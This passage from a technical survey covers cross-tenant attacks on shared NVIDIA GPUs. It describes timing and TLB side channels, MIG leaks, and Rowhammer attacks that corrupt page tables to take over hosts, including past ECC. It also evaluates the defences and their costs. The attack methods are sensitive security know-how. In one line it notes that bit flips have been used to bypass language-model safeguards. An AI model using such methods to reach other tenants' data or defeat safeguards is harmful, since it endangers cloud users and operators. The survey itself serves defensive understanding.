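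In the second case study, the victim opened web pages on a virtual desktop. The researchers recorded TLB activity for 100 websites and trained a classifier to recognise them. On new visits in the victim's virtual machine, it identified the right site 91% of the time on average, compared with 1% for random guessing. It was right every time for 44 of the sites, but only 45% of the time for the worst two. Sites from the same company, such as outlook.com and live.com, were easy to confuse. A real attacker would probably do worse, because people also visit sites that the classifier has never seen.

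Neither case study involved a language model, so it is unclear how much this attack would reveal about one. But the conditions it needs exist in public clouds. Jin and colleagues recorded clear traces in virtual machines they rented from Azure and Alibaba Cloud, without attacking other customers. Azure offered its shared A10s in five regions in 2022 and in 48 by 2025.

NVIDIA decided the issue was not a bug and lifted its embargo on the findings in March 2025. It told the researchers that newer GPU architectures would isolate TLBs better. In its reply, NVIDIA did not dispute the measurements or offer a fix to operators who already have A10s.

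### The length of a turn

An attacker can learn from the length of a turn even if the turn leaves no trace. The GPU switches early when a program runs out of work, so the length depends on what the program is doing. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues used turn lengths to identify the neural network that another program was training.

They first established that a turn on the GPUs they tested lasts about 2.1 ms at most. Their attacking program then repeatedly launches a kernel that needs slightly longer, 2.5 ms, and does nothing except count in a single thread. The GPU runs this kernel for 2.1 ms, gives the victim a turn and then lets the kernel finish. The victim's turn is thus sandwiched between the two parts of the kernel, and the attacker can calculate its length from the total time:

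total time = 2.5 ms of counting + victim's turn + about 0.2 ms of overhead.

A total of 3.2 ms means the victim ran for 0.5 ms, and a total of 4.5 ms means it ran for 1.8 ms. Over thousands of measurements, these times form a pattern that repeats as the network trains. Adding layers to the network lengthens the pattern because the GPU has more work in each round of training.

Kim and colleagues recorded these patterns for 20 well-known image-recognition networks and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They ran the attack on an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090, consumer cards from three GPU generations. The average F1 score was 94.40%, and it was almost as high when the victim trained on images that the attacker had not used, so the pattern depends mainly on the network rather than on its training data.

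Other programs on the GPU make the attack less reliable. On the RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues added one, two or three background programs, both when they recorded the patterns and when they carried out the attack. The F1 scores were:

| Background programs when recording | One during attack | Two during attack | Three during attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 87% | 75% | 50% |
| Two | 69% | 83% | 71% |
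| Three | 62% | 78% | 88% |

Accuracy depended less on the amount of noise than on whether it matched the noise in the recordings. The lowest accuracy was 50.16%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. An attacker could also use a standard monitoring tool to see how busy the GPU is, then choose a classifier trained under similar conditions.

The attack, which Kim and colleagues call "model recovery", only picks the most likely network from a list the attacker has prepared. It does not read any weights, and it cannot reconstruct a network that is not on the list. Knowing which network a competitor is training is worth much less than having a copy. The tests covered only the training of fairly small image networks on consumer cards, so they do not show whether an attacker could recognise a large language model answering requests on a data-centre GPU.

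The same method identified which of 200 websites a victim had opened in Chrome, with an average accuracy of 92%. Switching on MPS did not prevent this, because MPS combines only CUDA programs, so the browser's graphics work still took separate turns.

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) report in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that an earlier attack, Leaky DNN (2020), recovered details of a network's architecture, including its layer dimensions, by observing the GPU as it switched between tenants. According to Kim and colleagues, Leaky DNN read the GPU's performance counters from one virtual machine while another trained a network. The attackers got around NVIDIA's restriction on these counters by installing an older driver. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH reveals less about the network but needs only a timing function that any CUDA program can use.

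### Defences and their cost

None of these studies measured how much a defence would slow down a shared GPU, so operators have to rely mostly on vendors' and researchers' expectations.

Clearing the GPU between tenants is the only reliable protection against leftover data. An operator who gives whole GPUs to one tenant after another has to clear each GPU only when its tenant changes. If tenants take turns of 2 ms, the GPU may have to clear local memory and registers up to 500 times a second. AMD expects this clearing to reduce performance slightly, and expects a larger loss from no longer running processes in parallel. The larger loss grows with the number of processes that would otherwise have run together.

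Tenants can also make their own kernels overwrite local memory with zeros before the kernels finish. This is difficult in practice because much of the code is inside libraries. A compiler may also remove the instructions that write the zeros, because the program never uses them.

NVIDIA's software could stop the attack on vGPU by flushing the TLB at the end of every turn. Jin and colleagues expect this to slow programs significantly, because each program would have to look up its addresses again whenever it resumed. In their attack, probing and refilling the last-level TLB took about 0.1 ms, or 5% of a 2 ms turn. This is only a rough guide to the slowdown, and a real program might lose more or less time. Future GPUs could avoid flushing by giving each tenant a separate part of the TLB.

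Fixed turns hide how much work a tenant is doing. If a program finishes after 0.5 ms of a 2 ms turn, the GPU stays idle for the remaining 1.5 ms. Jin and colleagues found that turns barely varied under vGPU's equal-share and fixed-share policies. These policies would probably defeat an attack like TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, though nobody has published a test, but they do not remove traces from the TLB. Turns on Azure and on Vultr, another cloud provider, varied widely, which suggests that both use the default best-effort policy.

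Kim and colleagues suggest that Kubernetes can also equalise turns if every pod receives the same number of GPU replicas. This is doubtful, because a replica reserves no compute time and the GPU can still switch early. They also suggest restricting the timing function the attack uses or making it less precise, but warn that attackers may find another way to measure time.

Tenants can add noise by accessing memory at random during sensitive work. This makes attacks less accurate but doesn't prevent them, and it uses some of the tenants' GPU time. A tenant can also watch for an attack on the TLB by checking whether its own translations disappear unusually often. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH is harder to detect because the attacking program barely uses the hardware.

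NVIDIA told Kim and colleagues that such attacks are hard to eliminate without a large loss of performance. It advised users with very sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU resources. MIG instances do not take turns, but Jin and colleagues note that MIG does not support graphics interfaces on GPUs such as the A100 and H100, so it does not suit virtual desktops on those GPUs.

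| Defence | Leftover data | TLB traces | Turn length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing local memory and registers | Prevents leak | No effect | No effect | Some slowdown expected, no published figure |
| Flushing the TLB after each turn | No effect | Prevents leak | No effect | Significant slowdown expected, not measured |
| Fixed or padded turns | No effect | No effect | Probably prevents leak | Idle time whenever a tenant does not fill its turn |
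| Random memory accesses | No effect | Reduces leak | May reduce leak | Tenant's own GPU time, not measured |
| Restricting the timing function | No effect | No effect | Reduces leak | Tenants can no longer time their own programs as precisely |

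## What leaks when tenants run side by side

Multi-Process Service (MPS) and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) let tenants run at the same time. An attacker can therefore measure a neighbour's work as it happens, through any hardware or software they share, rather than by timing turns on the GPU. Under MPS, tenants share many resources, including the L2 cache and memory bandwidth. MIG partitions those two, so an attacker has to find something else that is still shared.

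The cache partitions isolate instances well. Gu and colleagues tested whether a program in one MIG instance of an H100 could push another instance's data out of the L2 cache, the effect that the cache attack over NVLink relies on. They filled one instance's share of the cache with known data and checked for missing entries while a program in another instance read and wrote memory, launched kernels and called the driver. They repeated the check 1,000 times for each activity. Data went missing only when a program destroyed its GPU context, which always made the GPU empty the L2 cache of every instance. Programs usually destroy their context only when they exit, so a spy gains little from this.

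Many older attacks therefore fail under MIG. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues used a GPU's memory chips as a side channel in *Not so Refreshing*. Gu and colleagues list this among the attacks that stop working once attacker and victim have separate instances. The attacks that still work rely on parts that MIG does not divide or on operations that affect the whole chip.

### The last-level TLB

NVIDIA described MIG as separating the entire memory system, but did not mention the translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) examined the TLBs of Turing GPUs and of Ampere GPUs, which introduced MIG.

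NVIDIA does not publish the structure of its TLBs, so the researchers first had to work it out. They made the GPU store a translation in a TLB, then changed the matching entry in the page tables to point to a different location. After accessing other addresses, they used the first address again. The GPU went to the old location if the TLB entry had survived, and to the new one if the other accesses had displaced it and the GPU had searched the page tables again. This test is more reliable than timing, which noise can distort.

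All MIG instances on these GPUs share the whole last-level TLB. A program in one instance can deliberately compete for TLB entries and slow down address lookups in another, which is enough for a covert channel. On Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances, the channel carried up to 31 kbit/s with about 99.8% accuracy, fast enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in about 8 milliseconds. It still carried more than 25 kbit/s with over 99.5% accuracy while the tenants were training neural networks.

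Spying on a tenant who does not cooperate is harder. Each instance also has its own smaller TLBs, which cover so much memory that ordinary programs seldom need the last-level TLB. Zhang and colleagues could tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using with 100% accuracy, but they call this study preliminary. Gu and colleagues point out that the TLB signal identifies a neighbour's neural network only while it is loading. A service that loads its model once and then runs for weeks would give a spy very few chances.

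The researchers told NVIDIA about the problem in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket for its developers, but the researchers had heard nothing more when they published in November 2023. NVIDIA has since said that its Hopper generation mitigates the TLB side channel, and Gu and colleagues repeat this claim without testing it. A mitigation in Hopper doesn't help operators who still rent out A100s and A30s. Zhang and colleagues implemented a countermeasure and report that it effectively stops the covert channel.

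### Memory frequency, video engines and PCIe

*Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, examines the parts of a GPU outside its compute units and caches. It identifies several that tenants share under MPS and one, the PCIe connection to the CPU, that they share even under MIG.

The first is the clock that sets the speed of the GPU's memory. On an RTX 3080, a consumer card, the memory runs at 405 MHz when the GPU is idle. Under MPS it rises to 9,251 MHz as soon as any client launches a kernel, even an empty one. Any user can read the current frequency through NVIDIA's monitoring library, without administrator rights. A sender can therefore signal to a receiver by controlling how long the frequency stays high, and the receiver does not need to run anything on the GPU. Giving each tenant a separate part of the memory would not prevent this, because the same clock sets the speed of all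 of it.

This signal is slow. The frequency does not drop immediately after a kernel finishes, so the sender can keep it high by launching empty kernels at short intervals. Miao and colleagues varied the number of launches from one to ten to test whether an observer could work out the number from how long the frequency stayed high. The durations were easier to tell apart with four seconds between launches than with half a second, but ten launches then took about 40 seconds. The tests used a desktop card that does not support MIG, so they do not show whether the memory clock of a data-centre GPU would leak in the same way.

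NVIDIA GPUs also have separate engines for encoding and decoding video, and some data-centre models have another for JPEG images. MPS does not divide these engines between clients, and any user can read how busy they are. When Miao and colleagues encoded large videos, the encoder ran at 100% for a time that depended on the video:

time at full use ∝ frame rate × length × width × height.

Doubling both the width and the height of a video keeps the encoder busy for four times as long. A spy who can see how long the encoder is busy learns roughly how much video a neighbour has processed, but may not be able to tell a long film at low resolution from a short clip at high resolution. MIG should prevent this leak because it assigns the video engines to particular instances.

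Under MIG, tenants' transfers to and from the CPU still compete for the PCIe connection. Miao and colleagues used the resulting slowdowns to build a channel between MIG instances.

According to Gu and colleagues, PCIe attacks of this kind work only if the victim moves a lot of data, for example when it is training a model or using one that is too large for GPU memory and has to be fetched in pieces. A model that fits in GPU memory hardly uses the link while it answers requests. Other devices on PCIe also add noise. Miao and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in February 2024, which acknowledged receiving them.

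### Memory barriers on the H100

Gu and colleagues found a leak that comes from memory barriers and does not depend on heavy data transfers. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program finish its earlier reads and writes before it starts later ones, so that one thread does not read a result before another has written it. Some barriers apply only to a small group of threads, while others apply to the whole GPU or the whole system.

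Gu and colleagues discovered the leak with NVIDIA's profiler, which counts events on the chip. They ran a kernel that did nothing except count. The profiler registered about 1,000 barrier requests in the L2 cache when this kernel ran alone, and about 42,000 when a program in another MIG instance was launching kernels. The counting kernel had issued none of the extra requests. The researchers concluded that launching a kernel makes the driver issue wide barriers, and that the GPU carries out the resulting work in every instance's part of the cache.

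Ordinary tenants usually cannot use the profiler, so the attack relies on timing. A program that directly issued barriers slowed ordinary reads in another instance by up to 3.2% on average, while one that launched kernels slowed them by only 0.6%. Individual measurements of these reads vary too much to be useful, but one type of read, which seems to enforce a stricter order, has much steadier timing. It took about 0.7% longer when a neighbour was launching kernels, or some 11 clock cycles in nearly 1,600, which was enough to show clearly whether the neighbour was launching them.

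As a covert channel, this had a capacity of 1.57 kbit/s, about a twentieth of the rate through the TLB. It matters more as a side channel, because language models launch kernels constantly. One run of the openly available model GPT-Neo 1.3B launched about 19,000 kernels and made fewer than 1,000 of the other driver calls that trigger barriers.

Different models launch kernels in different patterns. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces of each of 20 openly available models, varying the prompts, and trained a classifier on them. It identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.3%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. The same approach identified which of five social networks a graph-processing program was analysing, with a score of 98.4%.

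The traces also show how long a model spends on each stage of a request. Decode launches many short kernels and gives a strong signal, so the spy can see when it starts and ends. With GPT-Neo, an answer of 30 to 32 tokens took between 1.7 and 1.9 seconds to decode, and each further token added a fairly constant amount of time. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the researchers recovered the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. Prefill uses fewer, longer kernels and gives a weak signal, but they could still estimate the length of the prompt from it, except for models such as Llama-3.2 1B, whose prefill is extremely short. A long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary, for example, while a short prompt with a long answer suggests a writing request.

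These results assume that the victim handles one request at a time. Serving systems normally batch requests, so a spy would see a set of answer lengths without knowing which prompt each belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue that large services are less likely to use MIG, and that a lightly used model in a small instance often handles one request at a time. This is plausible, but it limits the attack to small deployments.

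Neighbours in other instances also add noise to the spy's measurements, because the spy cannot tell whose barriers it is measuring. When two other programs each launched 3,000 kernels a second, the covert channel's capacity halved to 0.77 kbit/s. Gu and colleagues did not report how much this noise would reduce the spy's accuracy in identifying models or counting tokens.

The attack worked equally well on an H200. On two older Ampere GPUs, the A100 and A30, barriers still crossed between instances, but launching a kernel did not trigger them. Cooperating programs could therefore communicate, but a spy could not follow a neighbour's launches. In this respect, the newer generation of MIG leaks more. The results were the same with several drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025.

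A tenant can hide its launches by renting a second instance and issuing random barriers there, but it then pays for hardware that does no useful work. Issuing the extra barriers inside the main program would need less hardware, but barriers slow memory access within their own instance far more than in neighbouring ones. Tenants can also merge many short kernels into a few long ones, which takes a lot of engineering, especially if the short kernels belong to NVIDIA's closed libraries.

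NVIDIA acknowledged the report in July 2025 and lifted its embargo that October. Gu and colleagues published in August 2026. NVIDIA gave them no details of a fix for Hopper, but said that stronger isolation in MIG on its newer Blackwell GPUs makes the signal harder to distinguish from noise, which is a weaker claim than saying the signal has been removed. The researchers also alerted AMD, whose CPX mode divides a GPU in a similar way, although they had no AMD hardware to test. AMD investigated the attack internally and said it would advise customers to follow established practices against side channels.

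### Page migration on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly over a fast link, but its own memory is faster, so hardware counters track which parts of the CPU's memory the GPU reads most often. By default, when a count reaches 256, the GPU interrupts the driver, which moves a 64 KB page into GPU memory. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev and colleagues show that both the counters and the driver leak information between MIG instances.

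The GPU has 256 counters in eight sets of 32, and each counter covers a 2 MB region of memory. All MIG instances share these counters. If tenants access more regions than a set has counters, the GPU reassigns a counter and loses its old count.

A receiver can detect this by reading one of its own pages 254 times, pausing, then reading it twice more. If its counter is still in place, the count reaches 256 and the page moves to GPU memory, where later reads are faster. This represents a 0. If a sender in another instance has displaced the counter during the pause, the count starts again and the page stays where it was, which represents a 1. Using two sets of counters instead of one raised the channel's rate from about 8,500 to 15,500 bits per second, and its error rate from 1.5% to about 5%.

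A spy can use the same effect to see which sets of counters a neighbour is using. About 94% of the time, this correctly identified which of ten small benchmark programs a victim was running. However, the attack required changing the victims' code to use ordinary CPU memory, because data already in GPU memory does not affect the counters.

The second leak comes from the driver and works even if the victim does not use these counters. On an idle system, the spy can read a page 20 to 30 more times after reaching the threshold before the move starts. If the driver is busy with a neighbour's requests, the spy has to wait longer. By triggering moves repeatedly and measuring each delay, the spy can record when a neighbour starts a program, allocates memory or launches kernels.

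This driver channel carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but it worked in only about half of the runs. It was more useful for spying. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the delays to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of about 94%. When they trained a classifier on one GH200 and tested it on another, from a different cloud provider and with a different driver version, it was right 72% of the time. This second result is a better guide to what a real attacker could achieve.

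The spy could even identify programs that ran only on the CPU, choosing among 25 benchmarks with a score of up to 89%. The researchers attribute this to a lock that the driver needs to move a page and that CPU threads hold when they change their memory layout. But they describe the lock as blocking a move only when the threads belong to the same process, which does not fully explain how one tenant's CPU activity delays another's page moves.

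The attack also estimates how much text a model has processed. The researchers gave 20 prompts to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and estimated the number of tokens from the position of a pattern in the delays that appears when the work ends. The average error was 4.6 tokens. The estimate covers the prompt and answer together, although the researchers describe it as prompt length. The prompts were 8 to 18 tokens long and the answers 9 to 128, so the attack mostly measured the length of the answer. Like Gu and colleagues, they assumed that the victim handles one request at a time.

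Much of the signal comes from programs starting up, loading a model and shutting down. A service that keeps its model loaded would probably leak less than the programs in these tests. Serverless platforms, which load models on demand, would be more exposed.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection, because the contention arises in the counters and the driver. They are right on this point, so NVIDIA's NVLink argument doesn't rule out either leak.

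NVIDIA's other argument is stronger, because the demonstrated attacks show which program is running and roughly how long it works, but not what it computes. The researchers expect finer attacks to be possible. If a spy's page and a victim's page lie in the same 2 MB region, both add to the same counter, so the spy can count the victim's reads of its page to within 5%. An attacker would first need to get a page next to the victim's in physical memory, and the researchers have not shown how the read count would reveal a prompt or a model's weights.

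### Which leaks need new chips

Most of these leaks come from parts that hold no tenant data, such as counters, clocks and address caches. That may be why MIG's partitions do not cover them, since MIG was designed around the large shared resources, where contention hurts performance most. The problem extends beyond MIG, as the host memory delays that Song and colleagues measured occur between tenants who each have a whole GPU.

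No spy in the four studies read a neighbour's data directly. Each spy either chose from a list of candidates prepared in advance or converted a duration into a length. The victims were also small. The largest language model in the *PAGE404* tests had about 3 billion weights, and MIG is unsuitable for models that need several whole GPUs. A company that serves a large proprietary model is therefore an unlikely target for these attacks, unless it also runs smaller models in MIG instances. The covert channels are far too slow to move a large model's weights, but they are a greater concern for secrets such as encryption keys if an attacker can plant a program in the victim's instance.

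Some fixes need only software or a different setting. An operator could lock the memory at one frequency, although the GPU would then use more power when idle. Running a separate driver for each tenant, as vGPU does on other systems, might stop the leak through driver delays, but NVIDIA does not support vGPU on the GH200's Arm processors. The leak might also just move to the vGPU manager, which the guest drivers would still share. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another attack, MIGraine, in which page faults leak information between MIG instances even when each belongs to a separate vGPU.

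Other leaks are part of the chip's design. On GPUs they already own, operators cannot give each instance its own migration counters or confine barriers to one instance. They can only weaken the signal, avoid the feature that causes the leak or keep untrusted tenants on separate GPUs. The table lists the options for each leak. Options marked "untested" follow from how the leak works, but none of the studies tried them.

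| Leak | Tested on | Possible without new chips | Change in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | Ampere GPUs with MIG | Zhang and colleagues' countermeasure | Hopper mitigates it, according to NVIDIA |
| Memory frequency | RTX 3080 with MPS | Lock the frequency or restrict who can read it (untested) | Not needed |
| Video and JPEG engines | Desktop and server GPUs with MPS | Use MIG where available | Not needed on GPUs with MIG |
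| PCIe bandwidth | Server GPUs with MIG | Keep the model in GPU memory | Divide the link's bandwidth between instances |
| Memory barriers | H100 and H200; covert channel only on A100 and A30 | Add random barriers or merge kernels, both costly | Blackwell weakens the signal, according to NVIDIA |
| Migration counters | GH200 with MIG | Switch off automatic page migration (untested) | Separate counters for each instance |
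| Driver delays | GH200 with MIG | Handle each tenant's requests separately in the driver (untested) | Not needed |

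## How a tenant can corrupt a neighbour's memory

Rowhammer lets a tenant change a neighbour's data, whereas a side channel only lets it observe the neighbour. An attacker that reads its own memory quickly and often enough can flip bits in physically nearby memory. Address translation doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never requests an address that belongs to another tenant. In July 2025, researchers reported the first such bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU, eight in total. By August 2026, researchers could take over a host whose GPU had error correction switched on.

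### Why reading one row can change another

GPU memory is a type of DRAM, which stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. Before the chip can read from a row, it has to activate it, which copies the whole row into a buffer. It closes that row before activating another one in the same bank.

The charge in a memory cell leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it. In GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs, a refresh command arrives about every 1.9 microseconds and restores some of the rows. Refreshing all the rows takes 32 milliseconds.

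Each activation also makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If an attacker activates a row thousands of times before the next refresh, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its value. Mutlu and Kim's *RowHammer* describes this as perhaps the first circuit-level failure to become a widespread security problem. Researchers reported it in 2014, in the memory of ordinary computers. The same cells tend to flip each time, so an attacker can look for weak cells in its own memory and exploit them later.

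The problem has grown as manufacturers pack cells more tightly. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites a minimum of about 139,000 activations to flip a bit in DDR3, an older type of CPU memory, and 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports measured minimums of 12,300 to 15,800 on four GPUs with GDDR6.

Memory makers responded with target row refresh. The chip samples the rows that programs activate most often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. But it can track only a few rows at a time, about 16 in GDDR6. Attackers therefore also read many decoy rows, so the chip refreshes the decoys' neighbours instead of the victim row.

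Decoys use up time that the attacker could have spent on the row that matters. The first GPU attack activated that row only about once per refresh command, which gives

32 milliseconds ÷ 1.9 microseconds ≈ 16,800 activations per refresh round.

This is barely above the minimum for the weakest cells, which helps explain why the first attack found so few flips.

### From damaged models to altered page tables

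In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto hammered an RTX A6000 for 30 hours per bank and found eight bit flips in four banks. They found none on an A100 with HBM2e, a type of stacked memory used in data-centre GPUs, or on a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6.

Flipping a single bit can ruin a neural network. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from 80% to 0.1% this way. Models usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which use some of their bits for an exponent. In one common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, and a weight that large can overwhelm the rest of the calculation. According to Lin and colleagues, researchers have also used bit flips to get past language models' safeguards. These attacks can damage a model, but they don't let the attacker read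 any data.

Three attacks published in 2026 gave the attacker much more control by changing page tables instead of weights. A page table entry contains the number of the physical page that a virtual address leads to. Suppose an entry contains the number 40, which is 101000 in binary. If the attacker flips the second bit from the left, the number becomes 111000, or 56. If page 56 holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can write to that table as if it were ordinary data, and can then map any part of GPU memory into its own address space.

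The hard part is getting the driver to put one page table on a weak memory cell and another where the altered entry will point. NVIDIA's driver keeps page tables together in 2 MB regions, and the first region is far from users' data. The driver places a new region among users' data only when the existing one is full. For GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues calculated that filling a region in the ordinary way would take about 256 GB of GPU memory, more than the A6000's 48 GB. They found a way to do it with 1 GB and used a timing signal to detect when the driver created a new region.

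Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs from the Ampere and Ada generations and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable, so the first A6000 was not unusually weak. Their attack, GDDRHammer, hammered the rows on both sides of the victim row and caused an average of 129 bit flips per bank, about 64 times as many as GPUHammer. It also let an ordinary user's program read and write all of the host's memory by changing the field in a page table entry that specifies whether a page is in GPU memory or host memory.

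In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues changed an entry in a page directory, which is one level above the page tables and points to them, so that it led to a fake page table they had written. A single suitable bit flip was enough for the whole attack. According to Tom's Hardware, they found 202 flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can reach host memory only if the IOMMU, which restricts the host memory a device may access, is off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default in BIOS settings. Switching it on protects the host from both attacks, but it doesn't protect co-tenants, because the IOMMU does not check a GPU's access to its own memory.

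GPUBreach combined a hardware fault with a weakness in the driver to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the driver's memory, because the GPU and driver exchange information there. Lin and colleagues used the GPU to put false values in that memory. The driver relied on those values and wrote to operating-system kernel memory outside its own buffers. This gave the attacker root, the highest level of access to the host.

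With access to all of GPU memory, Lin and colleagues could copy a language model's weights as well as the cryptographic keys. Unlike a side channel, this access gives the attacker the data itself, even if the model is unpublished. In the key-theft demonstration, the attacker and victim took turns on the GPU, as tenants do under time-slicing.

Google paid the researchers $600 for reporting GPUBreach. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice, which advised customers to turn on error correction. Turning on error correction worked against all four of these attacks.

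### How GPUThor produced more flips

The Toronto team then looked for a stronger attack, because the best attacks on CPU memory produced hundreds of times as many flips as any attack on a GPU. The CPU attacks activate the important row much more often than each decoy. This is difficult on a GPU because the memory system merges repeated reads of the same row into one activation. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the reads separate. They also found that target row refresh acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed, which leaves more time to hammer between refreshes.

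Together, these findings raised the number of activations between refreshes to as many as 110,000, or 6.6 times as many as with GPUHammer. The researchers then ran both methods on four Ampere workstation GPUs, hammering four banks of each for 24 hours per bank with error correction off:

| GPU | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB | Time to full memory access, GPUHammer | Time to full memory access, GPUThor |
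|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

The paper's headline increase of up to 23,500 times compares GPUThor's result on the A5000 with an earlier method's result on the A6000. When both methods ran on the same card, GPUThor produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many bit flips. This brings GPUs close to the worst published result for DDR4 memory, about 550,000 flips per GB.

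The time saved matters more to an attacker than the number of flips. Only flips in certain bits of a page table entry are useful, and finding one took most of the time in a GPUHammer attack. A tenant who rented an A6000 for an hour would probably have failed with GPUHammer but could succeed in about a minute with GPUThor.

### What error correction can repair

The error-correcting code (ECC) on NVIDIA's workstation GPUs is designed to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Extended Hamming (8,4), a small code that adds four check bits to every four data bits, works on the same principle.

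Number the eight positions from 1 to 8, and suppose the data is 1011. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits for three overlapping groups:

- Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The hardware sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. It then sets position 8 so that the whole word also contains an even number of 1s. For 1011, this gives 01100110.

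When the hardware reads the word, it counts the 1s again. If the total is odd, it treats the error as a single flipped bit and adds up the numbers of the failed groups to find the bit's position. If the total is even but some groups fail, at least two bits have flipped, and the hardware cannot locate them.

| Flipped positions | Word read | Failed groups | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
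| None | 01100110 | None | 4 | Data is correct |
| 5 | 01101110 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 1 + 4 = 5, so the hardware repairs position 5 |
| 5 and 6 | 01101010 | 1 and 2 | 4 | Hardware reports an error it cannot correct |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 01101000 | 4 | 3 | Hardware wrongly changes position 4, and the data becomes 1100 |

Three bit flips are the most dangerous case here. The hardware's attempted repair flips a fourth bit, and the resulting word, 01111000, passes every check even though four of its eight bits are wrong. The program continues with the wrong data, and the hardware records a successful correction.

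NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues assume that it protects each 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. They base this partly on earlier research and partly on tests in which two flips within 32 bytes were both corrected, as would happen if each half were protected separately. But eight check bits can correct every single flip and detect every double flip in at most 120 data bits, and 16 bytes contain 128. The real code must therefore either miss some double flips or have a different layout.

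The layout affects how many of GPUThor's flips would defeat ECC. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks across the four GPUs, and 782 double flips and four triple flips within 32-byte blocks. These counts are only predictions of what would happen with ECC on, so the tests with ECC running are better evidence.

### GPUThor with ECC on

The researchers could run those tests only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three GPUs did not let customers switch ECC on. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it silently miscorrected. Hammering one bank for a day caused an average of about 23.5 uncorrectable errors, or roughly one an hour. The researchers estimate that an A5000 would have one every 20 minutes.

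Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU, which is then unusable until the operator resets it. Lin and colleagues cite an average recovery time of 0.3 hours for a cloud server, which would mean about 5.5 hours of downtime a day. A hostile tenant could therefore keep interrupting its neighbours' work even without access to their data.

The errors also use up the GPU's spare memory. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU permanently retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares. The ninth error in one bank came in less than 18 hours, and the GPU then reported a failure that qualifies it for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy. Lin and colleagues warn that dishonest owners could use this to get free replacements. A tenant who rents a whole GPU could also leave it in this state for the next tenant, so operators have reason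 to check the number of retired rows between tenants.

ECC did not stop the attacker from taking over the host either. The researchers did this in two ways:

- With a double flip, the hardware detects the error, but running kernels continue for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them. During that time the GPU still uses the corrupted page table entry. The attack needs less than one millisecond to change the attacker's privileges in host memory, and the change remains after the GPU crashes. This works only if the IOMMU is off.
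- With a triple flip, the hardware miscorrects the data and nothing crashes. The attacker then has time to use GPUBreach's method, which also works with the IOMMU on.

Twenty-six of the 94 detected errors were in suitable positions, and so was the one silent error. Finding usable flips without triggering a crash took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. An attacker would therefore need the same physical GPU for several days, which is easy for a long-term customer but not for someone who gets a different GPU for each job.

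This is weaker evidence than the results with ECC off. It comes from a single card, and the version that defeats both ECC and the IOMMU relied on one triple flip. The researchers also had the GPU to themselves, which made it easier to predict where the driver would place page tables. Other tenants' programs might make the takeover less reliable but would not prevent the crashes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.

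Rowhammer research on CPUs had already shown that ECC was not a complete defence. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked DDR4 servers that used ECC memory. The Hacker News (April 2026) cited their work as a reason to treat ECC on GPUs as a temporary measure, and GPUThor confirmed the concern four months later.

The table below compares the five attacks. The flip rates are for the A6000 and come from the comparison in the GPUThor paper. Hu and colleagues report a higher rate for GDDRHammer, around 2,000 flips per GB.

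| Attack | Flips per GB | What the attacker achieved | Works with IOMMU on | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
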